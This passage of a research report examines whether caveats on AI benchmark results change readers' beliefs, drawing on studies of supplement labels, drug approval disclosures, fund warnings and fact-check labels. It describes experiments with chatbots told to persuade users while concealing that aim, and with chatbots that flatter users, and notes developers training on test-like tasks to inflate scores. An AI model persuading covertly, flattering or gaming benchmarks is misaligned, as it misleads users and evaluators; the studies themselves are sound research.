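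Putting the caveat on a linked methods page is no better. If people clicked the link as rarely as they click on Wikipedia references, the page would help at most 3 visitors in 1,000, even if everyone who clicked understood and applied the caveat.

A note under a chart at least appears with the result. The closest figure for how many readers notice one is the 60% of people who looked at a label at the end of an article, but a chart competes for attention more than an article's text does. *Advanced Consumer Behaviour Analysis* reports that in studies of product packaging, images and strong contrasts attract attention while people consistently neglect fine print. On a phone, the note may shrink with the chart until it is unreadable, and anyone who shares the image can crop out the note.

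The evidence favours putting the caveat in the chart's title or in the sentence that gives the number, in type of the same size. Epoch's headline could read that the best models "met 65% of the rubric items, which does not mean 65% of the job". Readers would not have to click or remember anything, and the wording would change with each result. The largest gain comes from putting the caveat on the page rather than behind a link. Fewer than 1% of Wikipedia page loads led to a click on a reference, while 40% to 90% of people in the eye-tracking experiment looked at a label on the page. The gain would be smaller in practice, because people read more carefully in a laboratory. Larger type and a box come second, since they doubled recognition but only to 11%. A rule about where a caveat must appear would therefore probably help more than a rule about its type size.

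In a 2021 OECD experiment on personalised pricing, most participants did not recall seeing the notice that accompanied every personalised price, even though it was short, fairly large and on a simple web page. How many recalled it depended on the exact wording, so the OECD suggested that some people may have seen the notice without understanding it.

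## Whether readers understand what a disclaimer limits

Someone who reads a disclaimer still has to work out which conclusions it rules out and which it allows. The closest evidence on how well people do this comes from experiments on dietary supplements, food and prescription drugs, where some labels and advertisements state how well research supports a claim. A caveat on an AI evaluation has much the same purpose. None of these experiments used an AI result, so applying their findings to readers of AI results is an inference from another field.

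### Supplement labels

Supplement makers in the United States may claim that an ingredient helps a normal function of the body, as in "supports heart health", but not that it prevents or treats a disease. A label with such a claim must carry a disclaimer that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not evaluated the statement and that the product is "not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease".

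Neither half of the disclaimer tells shoppers whether the supplement works. They could easily take "not evaluated" to mean that nobody has tested the product. But Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) point out in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* that researchers have tested fish oil in several large trials and found that it does not prevent heart attacks or similar events. When an AI developer writes "these results have not been independently verified", readers similarly cannot tell whether nobody has tried to verify them or somebody tried and failed.

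*Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) describes two experiments that tested the supplement disclaimer. In the first, 78 supplement users rated an invented energy supplement, and those who saw the disclaimer rated it no differently from those who did not. The second, with 199 people and a diet supplement, gave the same result overall, but supplement users thought better of the product when it carried the disclaimer. People did consider the product less safe when they saw a warning about high blood pressure, heart attack and stroke, which named harms they could suffer rather than the product's legal position. Samples this small could have missed a modest effect of the disclaimer.

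Assadourian and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 4,403 US adults, but varied the claim instead of the disclaimer. In the first of two surveys, 2,239 people each saw one of four randomly assigned fish oil labels. When the label had no health claim, 53.9% thought the product was likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 62.5% when it said "supports heart health". A label that said "supports cognitive function" raised the share who expected a lower risk of dementia from 39.6% to 47.4%.

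The second survey used an invented supplement, Viadin H, so that nobody could already have an opinion about it. About 40% of people who saw a heart claim thought it would reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 20% to 23% of those who saw a brain claim. Some people evidently answered at random, since a few in every group said Viadin H would prevent cancer, but random answers cannot explain the difference between the groups.

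The labels in each survey differed only in their claims, so the study did not test whether the mandatory disclaimer works. One fish oil group saw a label that said on the front that the product "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease" and added a qualification in smaller type on the back, describing the research as "supportive, but not conclusive". In that group, 60.3% expected fewer heart attacks, nearly as many as in the group that saw "supports heart health". But no group saw the "may reduce risk" claim without the small type, so the study cannot show whether the qualification prevented any misreadings.

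Calling a test a "reasoning" or "safety" benchmark can suggest a broad conclusion before the reader reaches any caveat, much as "heart health" does on a fish oil label. In the fish oil survey, the label made no significant difference to people who already took fish oil. Among everyone else, "supports heart health" raised belief that it prevents heart attacks from 43.3% to 56.0%. The name and the caveat may therefore matter most for a benchmark that readers have never heard of.

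A disclaimer can also depend on knowledge that its readers lack. Under an agreement between Polish broadcasters and manufacturers, television adverts for supplements must identify the product as a supplement and state that it has no medicinal properties. Wierzejska, Wiosetek-Reske and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Trust and Attitudes Towards Advertisements for Dietary Supplements*, did not test this notice, but gave 397 Polish adults the text of radio adverts. They found that 40.3% of respondents believed supplements were over-the-counter medicines. The word "supplement" would not have told these respondents that a product wasn't a medicine. Likewise, readers need to know what a benchmark leaves out to understand the disclaimer "this is only a benchmark score".

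### Qualified health claims

The FDA also allows *qualified health claims*, which link a food or supplement to a lower risk of disease and describe how strong the evidence is. The FDA sorts this evidence into four levels, from A to D (Berhaupt-Glickstein, Hooker and Hallman, 2019, *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products*). A claim at level A needs no disclaimer, but at the other levels the label must describe the weakness of the evidence in words, without showing the letter. For example, a claim that calcium supplements may reduce the risk of polyps comes with the FDA's conclusion that "there is little scientific evidence to support this claim".

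Most US consumers misunderstand these statements, according to earlier research that Berhaupt-Glickstein and colleagues cite. They think the wording describes the quality of the product, when it describes the quality of the evidence. The mistake is understandable, because shoppers want to know whether to buy the product. They therefore take "little evidence" on a package of calcium tablets to mean that the tablets are poor. Someone who reads "this benchmark has not been well validated" in an AI report could similarly conclude that the model did badly. The sentence means that the score is weak evidence about the model, whether the score is high or low.

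Berhaupt-Glickstein and colleagues then compared seven wordings of the claim that green tea may reduce the risk of breast or prostate cancer. A tea company, the FDA and a federal court had written them during a long legal dispute. Each of 1,335 adults aged 55 or over saw one version. For half of them, the researchers replaced green tea with "yukichi fruit juice" and cancer with an invented disease, to remove the influence of existing beliefs.

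On average, participants rated the evidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 12, which corresponds to level D, the FDA's grade for the green tea claim. This looks much better than the earlier research, but the claim stayed on the screen and the question asked directly about evidence, which shoppers may never think about. Because all seven versions described the same weak evidence, people who gave every health claim a 2 would have done just as well. The experiment therefore cannot show whether readers can tell strongly supported claims from weakly supported ones.

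Participants who saw the tea company's wording thought the evidence was stronger and were more willing to buy the product than those who saw the FDA's. The FDA had rejected the company's wording as scientifically inaccurate. AI developers would have the same incentive to make their evidence look stronger if a law required them to describe the limits of their evaluations but let them choose the words.

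### The Florida dentistry experiment

A disclaimer can be accurate and still lead people to a worse choice. Any licensed dentist in Florida may fit dental implants, though few have formal training in fitting them. The American Academy of Implant Dentistry awards credentials to dentists with substantial training and experience. Florida required dentists who advertised these credentials to add that neither the American Dental Association nor the state's dental board recognised implant dentistry as a specialty or the academy as "a bona fide specialty accrediting organization".

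Green and Armstrong tested this disclaimer on 317 people in Florida shopping malls in 2007. Each participant saw advertisements for two fictional dentists and recommended one to a friend who needed an implant. Dr Reed had the academy's credential and Dr Smith had none. Some people saw Reed's advertisement without a disclaimer, some with Florida's, and some with a gentler version that described what the academy does and said it was independent of the American Dental Association.

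| Disclaimer on Reed's advertisement | People | Recommended Smith, who had no credential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 13% |
| Florida's required wording | 100 | 21% |
| Gentler wording | 105 | 15% |

Florida's disclaimer stated only what two organisations did not recognise. Many readers seem to have overlooked the organisations and the word "specialty", and concluded that the academy was "not bona fide". Of those who saw the disclaimer, 48% agreed that the academy was "not a bona fide credentialing organization", compared with 36% of those who did not see it. Some apparently considered a doubtful credential worse than none. Smith had no credential, so his advertisement carried no disclaimer to raise doubts.

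If this applies to AI, a developer who publishes a test result with a caveat could look worse than a competitor who tested nothing. A rule that requires caveats only from developers who publish results would create this comparison.

The experiment is weak evidence for the size of the effect. With groups of about 100, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from roughly −2 to +18 points, so chance alone could have produced it. Green and Armstrong also ran the study for a court case over the disclaimer, and the judge found their evidence compelling. The interviewers did not know the study's purpose or sponsor, which reduces the risk that they steered people's answers. However, Green and Armstrong chose the questions, and they argue in their paper that proper testing would probably end mandatory disclaimers.

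### Drugs approved on surrogate measures

A *surrogate measure* is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. In medicine, a blood test or the size of a tumour might stand in for how a patient "feels, functions, or survives" (Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024, *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*). Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness because it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must generally run further trials to find out whether the benefit exists. Cherla reports in *Communication of information about new cancer drugs* that only 20% of fast-tracked cancer drugs eventually show meaningful improvements in survival or quality of life.

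The FDA has tested two ways of explaining this to the public on a website for a fictional drug. Its notice *Accelerated Approval Disclosures on Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Websites* (2022) gives both wordings. One group saw a technical disclosure, based on labels for doctors, which said that approval rested on "response rate" and that "an improvement in survival or disease-related symptoms has not been established". Another group saw a plain disclosure, which said that the drug had returned blood counts to normal, but that researchers "do not know if [Drug X] helps people live longer or feel better". A third group saw no disclosure.

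In the preliminary results, the plain wording helped people understand the basis of the approval, but understanding was low overall. The researchers also varied the size, colour and position of the disclosures. The notice gives no results for prominence, but it says the FDA expected more people in a follow-up study to notice a prominent disclosure and let it affect their view of the drug.

Most disclosures on drug companies' websites use harder language. In a content analysis that the FDA cites, 27% of websites for drugs with accelerated approval did not disclose that status, and 79% of the disclosures on the others used at least some medical terms. One public commenter on the FDA's research was concerned that too much disclosure could put people off useful drugs, and suggested removing the part about unknown outcomes, which is the only part that directly tells patients what the surrogate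 does not show.

A proposed law would create a "conditional" approval for drugs, with a notice that the drug "has not received full approval" and that the FDA may withdraw the approval at short notice. Luke Chen and colleagues showed this text to 1,597 cancer survivors, mostly women, as Craven (2026) reported in *Study: Patients may not understand evidentiary differences*. After reading it, 55.8% believed that researchers had extensively tested whether the drug worked, and only 11.7% believed that they had not. Everyone in the survey saw the notice, so the misreading may have been even more common without it. Still, most readers came away with the wrong idea. The notice described the drug's legal status, and readers could reach the right conclusion only if they already knew how much evidence full approval takes.

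Cherla's statement about surrogates was more direct. It said that a fictional lung cancer drug, Zenova, "has only been shown to shrink the size of tumors", and that nobody knew whether it helped patients feel better or live longer. In a 2025 survey of 1,105 US adults, 212 read this statement, and the share of them willing to take the drug fell from 67.9% before reading it to 53.3% afterwards. A statement that researchers had followed patients for only a short time lowered willingness by about 5 percentage points.

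Cherla concludes that brief explanations improve understanding, but the survey had no question about what the statements meant. Respondents answered the same question before and after receiving new information, and the repetition may have hinted that they should change their answer. Every group read a statement, so there was no comparison with people who read none. Across all the statements, the share who felt certain that the drug would work well fell only from 37.1% to 34.5%. Many people who became less willing to take the drug may have been reacting to bad news in general.

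A randomised trial by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin gives better evidence. They assigned 2,944 US adults to one of three explanations about a pair of cholesterol drugs, according to Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011). Brief explanations of the uncertainty about drugs approved on surrogate outcomes improved people's choices. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* gives the trial's conclusion that explanations without advice worked as well as those that told people what to do. A caveat on an AI evaluation may therefore not need to tell readers how far to trust the system, if it clearly explains what the score does not establish.

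### How far a benchmark resembles a surrogate measure

Benchmark scores and tumour size can both be measured early and cheaply, while the outcomes people care about take longer to observe. A model can pass a set of prepared tasks without being much use in a workplace, just as a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. In both cases the measurement may be accurate, but readers are mistaken if they treat it as a measurement of the outcome they care about.

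The comparison is also weaker because patients and doctors broadly agree on what a cancer drug is for, so Cherla could say exactly what the surrogate left open. Many benchmarks lack even an agreed definition of what they measure, so a publisher who wants to write "we do not know if this model can..." must first decide which ability to name.

A surrogate used for accelerated drug approval also has to be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and a later trial checks whether it did. No comparable rule applies to benchmarks. Developers can train a model on tasks like those in the test, which can raise the score without making the model more useful. A benchmark can also understate what a system does in practice, whereas the usual worry about a drug surrogate is that it overstates the benefit.

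Some benchmarks are closer to samples of the outcome than to surrogates for it. If a company wants a model to prepare price quotes from spreadsheets, a test of that task measures part of the outcome itself, and its caveat should describe which tasks the sample leaves out. The caveat for a test of exam questions should explain that nobody has shown a link between the answers and useful work.

Patients can also ask a doctor what a disclosure means, but the doctor may not explain it. Dhruva and colleagues asked 244 US physicians about their own practice. Half said they usually told patients when a product's approval rested on a surrogate, and 32% did not consider it relevant. Physicians also often lack the information. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) found in *New cancer drug approvals* that the FDA reported to clinicians less than half of the important uncertainties in trials of new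 cancer drugs. Most readers of an AI score have nobody to ask, so the caveat has to be clear on its own.

### Choosing the words

Readers interpret vague words in their own ways. Many took "supports heart health" to mean "prevents heart attacks". A caveat such as "results may not reflect real-world performance" is just as vague, since it could apply to a model that fails at half of all real tasks or to one that fails at one in a hundred. A number is more informative if readers know what it counts, and a numerical range or a drug facts box (a table of a drug's benefits and harms) can add more. But a bare percentage is also easy to misread, as Epoch's 65% shows. None of these experiments compared a vague caveat directly with a numerical one.

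Some evidence suggests that specific disclosures influence readers more than general ones. In interviews for *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*, each doctor read three statements about a drug's unapproved use. After the statement that gave specific findings against the use, over three quarters said they would not prescribe the drug for it or would be less likely to. Slightly under half said the same after a general statement that unsupportive data might exist. Most preferred the specific version because it told them more. The interviews recorded only what doctors said they would do. The specific statement also contained worse news, so wording may explain only part of the difference.

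Green and Armstrong argue that negative sentences are harder to understand than positive ones, and that disclaimers contain many of them. They describe a test of corrective statements that FTC lawyers had proposed for two painkillers. When 451 people chose among possible meanings, only 24% of their choices were correct. The statements may also have been confusing for reasons other than negation.

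In another of Green and Armstrong's examples, 600 doctors and pharmacists saw a drug company's advertisement with or without a note that two similarly named firms were not connected. The note reduced wrong answers from 58% to 46%. Oddly, fewer people thought the firms were related after reading that they were related than after reading that they were not. Green and Armstrong conclude that mandated messages increased confusion in all 18 experiments they reviewed, but the 12-point drop in wrong answers does not fit that conclusion well. Negative disclaimers can help, though nearly half of a highly educated audience still answered incorrectly here.

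Technical terms are a simpler problem, which publishers can address by describing the result in plain words. The FDA replaced "response rate" with "returned blood counts to normal", and an AI publisher could likewise replace "pass@1", a common benchmark term, with "the share of tasks the model solved on its first attempt".

A caveat should probably also name the wrong conclusion readers are most likely to draw. Cherla's statement did this by mentioning how long patients live, but the notice in the proposed law did not. But readers may remember the wrong conclusion and forget that it was wrong. In two experiments that Green and Armstrong describe, 146 people saw health claims, some marked as false, and later remembered some of the false ones as true. Repeating that a claim was false made this worse after three days, and older adults were more prone to it. It may help to state the supported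 conclusion first and give a reason for rejecting the wrong one, so that readers have something else to remember.

A typical caveat under a benchmark chart might read, "Benchmark results may not be indicative of real-world performance." The version below is an illustration with an invented test and figures.

> The model produced acceptable work on 160 of 200 accounting tasks. Each task came with all the documents it needed. This does not mean that the model can do 80% of an accountant's job, because accountants also have to find missing documents and question clients, which we did not test.

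The rewrite starts with what the result supports, so readers have less reason to dismiss the whole test. It counts tasks, which makes the 80% harder to mistake for a share of the job, and it uses its one negative sentence to rule out the most important misreading. But it is about six times as long as the original, and some people will stop reading before the end. If there is room for only one line, "160 of 200 prepared tasks, not 80% of an accountant's job" gives both the number and its limit.

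## Whether a disclaimer changes what readers believe and do

A reader can notice the caveat on Epoch's result, understand that a score of 65% of rubric items doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, and still believe that AI can do most of Epoch's work. The experiments below measured what people believed or chose, using chatbots, shopping offers, investment funds and news posts. None tested a caveat on an AI evaluation, so all of this evidence is indirect, although several of the most recent experiments concern AI.

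### Notices on a persuasive chatbot

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether knowing what a chatbot is or knowing its purpose better helps people resist its persuasion. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each rated one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, chatted with a bot that argued for the policy, and then rated the policy again. The bot was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

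One group saw a plain chat window. A second group first spent at least ten seconds on a page that showed the EU's "AI generated" badge and said they were about to talk to an AI. A banner repeated this during the chat. A third group saw the same page with the bot's purpose and instructions added, including the instruction to conceal that purpose.

| Notice | Average shift towards the policy | Recalled the notice |
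|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 97.8% |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points | 79.1% |

The AI label made no practical difference. An equivalence test ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, the limit Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had set in advance. Adjusted for people's starting opinions, the estimated effect was 0.06 points (90% interval about −2 to +2). Nearly everyone recalled the label, so inattention cannot explain the result.

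The likely explanation is that people learned nothing from the AI label. When asked who they had been talking to, 98% to 99% of every group said an AI chatbot, including the group without a label. In that group, 29.5% remembered an AI label they had never seen. The bot's purpose was less obvious, and disclosing it cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who read about the purpose also argued against the bot more in their heads, but they were not significantly angrier. They seem to have examined its arguments more closely, with little sign that they resented the warning.

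The third notice disclosed the bot's purpose, its method and its instruction to conceal that purpose. The instruction alone might have made people suspicious, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three. It also did not measure whether people could tell good evidence from bad, so those whose views shifted less may have rejected both.

The EU's AI Act requires only the first kind of notice, that people are dealing with an AI. A caveat such as "this is a benchmark score" would probably be just as ineffective for readers who already know what a benchmark is. It would not tell them what they cannot see for themselves, such as whether the developer trained the model on tasks very similar to those in the test.

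### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. They analyzed data from 2,610 people who had been in a personal dispute. Each person discussed the dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Earlier studies had found that such chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict.

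Roughly a quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated only that the chatbot was an AI, not a human, much like the reminders some laws require for companion chatbots. The second warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

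Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less, with effect sizes between 0.11 and 0.18. People also found it less objective and were less inclined to use it again. The plain AI banner had no significant effect on any of these ratings. The results for how sure people were that they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, the two outcomes that matter most, were less clear. In the table below, positive numbers mean the banner helped.

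| Banner | Less sure of being right, d (95% interval) | More willing to make amends, d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Flattery warning | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Flattery warning with harms | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of these effects is statistically significant. But Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest, and had planned to conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if the interval stayed below that. Only two of the six intervals clearly stay below 0.15. Three reach 0.17 to 0.20, and one ends at 0.15. The data therefore do not exclude a small benefit, and the paper's title is stronger than its results justify.

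The contrast between trust and influence may also be smaller than it looks. The flattery warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by a statistically significant 0.11. They also reduced people's certainty of being right by 0.08 to 0.09, which was not significant, but the difference between those estimates could be due to chance. Every participant also talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment could not measure how much influence a warning could have removed.

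Even so, lower trust is poor evidence that a disclaimer has improved people's judgement. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with a series of cards explaining the risks of using AI for health information. Among 500 people, the cards lowered trust more than the disclaimer did (d = 0.45), and cards written specifically about health lowered it further. But people did not become more confident overall about when to rely on AI. Confidence rose among those who knew more about AI and fell among those less inclined towards analytical thinking.

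Zhou and colleagues did not test whether readers made better decisions, and a confident reader can still be wrong. Their study also had no group without a disclaimer, so it cannot show what effect the generic disclaimer had. The results suggest that a disclaimer could make most readers more suspicious of an AI result while helping only better-informed readers interpret it.

### Rebates

A notice can even make people more likely to choose what it warns against. Shops in the United States often offer mail-in rebates, which refund part of the price if the buyer posts a form and proof of purchase, but many buyers never do. Mercer and Taha (2015), in *Unintended Consequences*, tested two disclosures that might make shoppers more realistic about whether they would claim the rebate.

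The researchers asked 549 US consumers to choose between two portable DVD players. The Panasonic was slightly better and cost $169.99. The Sony cost $179.99 with a $40 rebate, so it was cheaper only for people who claimed the rebate. The notices appeared at the bottom of the Sony advertisement.

| Notice on the Sony advertisement | Chose the Sony |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| About 30% of buyers claim rebates like this one | 55% |
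| People often overestimate their chance of claiming, with reasons | 59% |
| Both | 72% |
| The player is refurbished (no rebate notice) | 21% |

Both disclosures made the Sony more popular. Without a disclosure, 46% of people chose the Sony with the $40 rebate, compared with 65% of another group who were offered the $40 as an instant discount. So people seem to have taken the trouble of claiming a rebate into account. With the disclosures, the rebate was about as popular as the discount.

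The refurbished notice had the same size, colour and position, and it made people less willing to buy. They were evidently reading the small print, so the problem was how they used the information. However, the experiment had seven groups, with about 80 people in each if the groups were equal in size. On that assumption, the 26-point difference between no disclosure and both disclosures has a 95% interval from about 11 to 41 points. Participants also only said what they would buy, without spending any money.

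### "Past performance" warnings on investment funds

Advertisements for US investment funds that feature past returns must warn that "past performance does not guarantee future results", which closely parallels a caveat on a benchmark score. Research mostly finds that a fund's run of good returns reveals very little about the next year. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) point out in *Worthless Warnings?* that companies advertise such runs anyway because their fees depend on how much money they manage.

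Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, showed 167 people advertisements for two invented funds with the same average return. One had risen steadily for 4, 7 or 11 quarters, and the other had no pattern. The longer the steady run, the more people preferred that fund. Some participants also saw a warning, but it made no significant difference, although 81% of them later recognised it.

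People also agreed with the warning. But when asked what it meant, they mostly took it to mean that past returns are "a helpful but uncertain indicator", which scored 7.0 out of 9 for agreement, compared with 4.3 for the idea that past returns are completely irrelevant. The warning is literally true on either reading, so people could accept it and keep choosing funds as before. The disclaimer "Benchmark results may not reflect real-world performance" has the same weakness, since readers can agree with it and still assume that the results usually reflect real-world performance.

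In a second experiment, with 120 people, Johnson and colleagues tested a blunter text. It said that, according to scientific research, funds "cannot perform any better than luck" and that past performance is therefore irrelevant. People's stated likelihood of buying the fund fell from 6.6 out of 9 with the standard warning to 5.7 with the blunter text. In a third experiment, with 70 people, those who saw the blunter text no longer preferred the fund with the longer run. They still gave that fund $541 of an imaginary $1,000, which was not significantly less than the $604 it received from the group that saw the standard warning.

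These samples are small, and AI publishers could not honestly copy the wording. The blunt text is a little too strong even for funds, because some research has found lasting differences between them, for example because of their costs. A statement that benchmark scores are irrelevant would be plainly false, since scores carry some information about a system and readers need to know how much.

A larger study found an alternative that does not require overstatement. In *Persistence is futile*, Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021) had about 1,600 people choose between two simulated funds 60 times, with a cash bonus that depended on the returns. The funds differed only in fees and random variation, so the cheaper one was the better choice. Everyone in the disclaimer groups had to click to confirm they had read the text, which then stayed on the screen.

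| Participants and type of fund | No disclaimer | Standard warning | Fee disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced investors, index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Experienced investors, managed funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| Inexperienced investors, index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The percentages show how often people chose the cheaper fund. The standard warning did not improve choices overall, and people with low financial literacy chose worse with it than without it. The fee disclaimer said that some people invest based on past performance, but that "funds with low fees have the highest future results". It raised the share of inexperienced investors who chose the cheaper fund by more than 23 percentage points. People learned from it to use fees instead of past returns, whereas the standard warning only cast doubt on past returns.

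### Labels that do change beliefs

Labels on false news have worked much better. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw warnings from professional fact-checkers on most of the false posts. The labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%, relative to groups without labels, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024).

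Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, the labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%. Martel and Rand suggest that these people may accept that a particular headline is false while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or that the label may prompt them to look for other signs that something is wrong. They also suggest that some Republicans may have reported distrust mainly out of party loyalty. The experiments measured intentions to share rather than actual sharing, but their sample of 14,133 people was far larger than that of any consumer disclaimer study above.

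Correcting a false news story is easier than qualifying a benchmark score. Readers of a fact-check label only have to stop believing the whole claim, while readers of a caveat have to accept the score but reject one inference from it. The wording of the label also matters. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* reports that "disputed" works less well than "rated false", and vague AI caveats are closer to "disputed".

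AI labels can also work when they tell people something they didn't know. *Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. Viewers may well not realise that a picture in a feed is artificial, whereas almost everyone in the persuasion experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot.

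The best evidence that a short general warning can reduce AI influence comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warnings cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

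In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side their chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. This suggests that people may mainly need to know that a chatbot could have a hidden motive. But the intervals for both warnings were wide, so the extra detail could still be useful.

General trust in AI fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100 in these experiments, which was not statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues found the reverse, with lower trust but no reliable fall in influence, and Martel and Rand found that labels work on people who distrust the labels' source. Trust and influence can evidently change separately, so asking readers only how much they trust an AI system cannot show whether a caveat corrected their conclusions.

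### Why people discount or defy disclaimers

The simplest explanation for most of the failures is that people accept the disclaimer, but it gives them no reason to change their minds. They already knew they were talking to an AI, or they read "does not guarantee" as "usually predicts". The evidence for this is fairly good, because researchers asked people directly what they knew and how they understood the text. Several other common explanations have less support.

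Disclaimers may fail because first impressions persist. A reader who sees "65%" forms a view of the model at once, and a caveat further down can only revise it. Johnson and colleagues suspected this after their first experiment, so in the second they put the warning above the fund's results for half of the participants. The position did not significantly affect people's interest in buying, though with six groups of about 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But labels on misleading posts seem to work better immediately after the content than before it, which is hard to explain if first impressions are the main obstacle. First impressions also cannot explain why the AI label failed in the persuasion experiment, where people read it before the conversation began.

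A disclaimer may also make readers trust a result more, because a company that admits the limits of its test may seem honest. Research on advertising has found that admitting an important weakness can make an advertisement more persuasive, and supplement users in one small experiment thought better of a diet product that carried the official disclaimer. Zhou and colleagues also cite research in which certifications for AI systems raised people's initial trust and made them less vigilant. But the flattery warnings lowered trust, and people who read the persuasive chatbot's instructions felt colder towards it and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Those notices revealed bad behaviour, and a developer's modest caveat about its own test might have a different effect. These experiments did not include such a caveat.

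People may also believe that warnings apply only to others. Mercer and Taha asked participants how likely they were to claim the rebate, and how likely other buyers were. Without a disclosure, people rated their own chances 23 percentage points higher than other people's. Among those who had read only that about 30% of buyers claim, the gap was 39 points. This is good evidence that people exempt themselves, but it does not prove that they became more confident, because the gap would also grow if they only lowered their estimate for others.

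Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their participants may likewise have thought that flattery misleads only other people, though they did not measure this. This explanation probably matters less for AI evaluations, because a disclaimer such as "this score does not measure working time" describes the test, not the reader's weaknesses. It would matter more for a caveat such as "readers tend to overestimate what this score means".

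Mercer and Taha favour another explanation for the rise in sales, *reactance*, in which people want something more when they feel pushed away from it. They did not measure it, and it seems an unlikely response to a sentence about how many buyers claim a rebate. The disclosures may just have drawn more attention to the $40. In other fields, fears that corrections strengthen people's belief in false claims have not held up, according to *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. A disclaimer can backfire, but more often it has no effect.

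The last explanation is that publishers who have printed a disclaimer may feel free to exaggerate because they have warned everyone. This idea comes from research on advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. None of the experiments above tested it, because the researchers wrote both the claims and the disclaimers. Fund companies do keep advertising past returns above a warning that those returns guarantee nothing. Johnson and colleagues cite a count in which 62% of advertisements for share funds in *Money* magazine mentioned past returns. But the companies would have the same commercial reason to mention them without the warning.

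Disclosure by an adviser can also put pressure on the person being advised. A 2013 paper by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, cited in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reports that disclosure increased people's compliance with advice they distrusted. This pressure is more likely face to face than with a published score.

### When disclaimers have worked

Nearly all the successful disclaimers gave people new information that mattered to their choice. Shoppers could not see that the DVD player was refurbished, and people talking to the persuasive chatbot could not see its instructions. But it is not enough for the information to be new. Many shoppers presumably did not know that only 30% of buyers claim a rebate, but they could decide that the figure did not apply to them.

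A more concrete notice about rebates did help. Mercer and Taha describe an experiment in which people chose between a product with a rebate and one without, then read the five steps needed to claim the money. About 20% of those who had chosen the rebate changed their minds. They could imagine filling in the form and posting it, which is harder to dismiss than a statistic about other buyers.

Statistics can work too when they describe the consequences of a choice. In another study that Mercer and Taha describe, people taking out payday loans (short-term, high-interest loans) saw how long such loans usually last. Among typical borrowers, 25% repay without renewing the loan, and 40% renew it five or more times. Borrowers who received this information borrowed 17% less. This is stronger evidence than a study of imaginary purchases would provide, because the borrowers were making real decisions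 about their own money.

The source of a disclaimer probably matters as well, but the evidence is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites one study in which labels from fact-checkers were better at discouraging people from sharing false news than labels from news media, the public or an AI. If the same is true of AI evaluations, a caveat from an independent evaluator should have more effect than the same caveat from the developer, who usually writes it.

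The fee disclaimer suggests that Epoch could also improve its own disclaimer by giving readers a better fact to rely on. "65% of the rubric is not 65% of the job" rules out one conclusion but leaves 65% as the only number available. Epoch could add that it would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a human had submitted it, which would give readers another basis for judging how close AI is to doing the job. Some might then wrongly conclude that AI is useless for such work, so Epoch would also need to mention the charts that AI already makes for it. Nobody has tested whether readers would draw better conclusions from that version.

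## What happens to caveats when capability results are repeated

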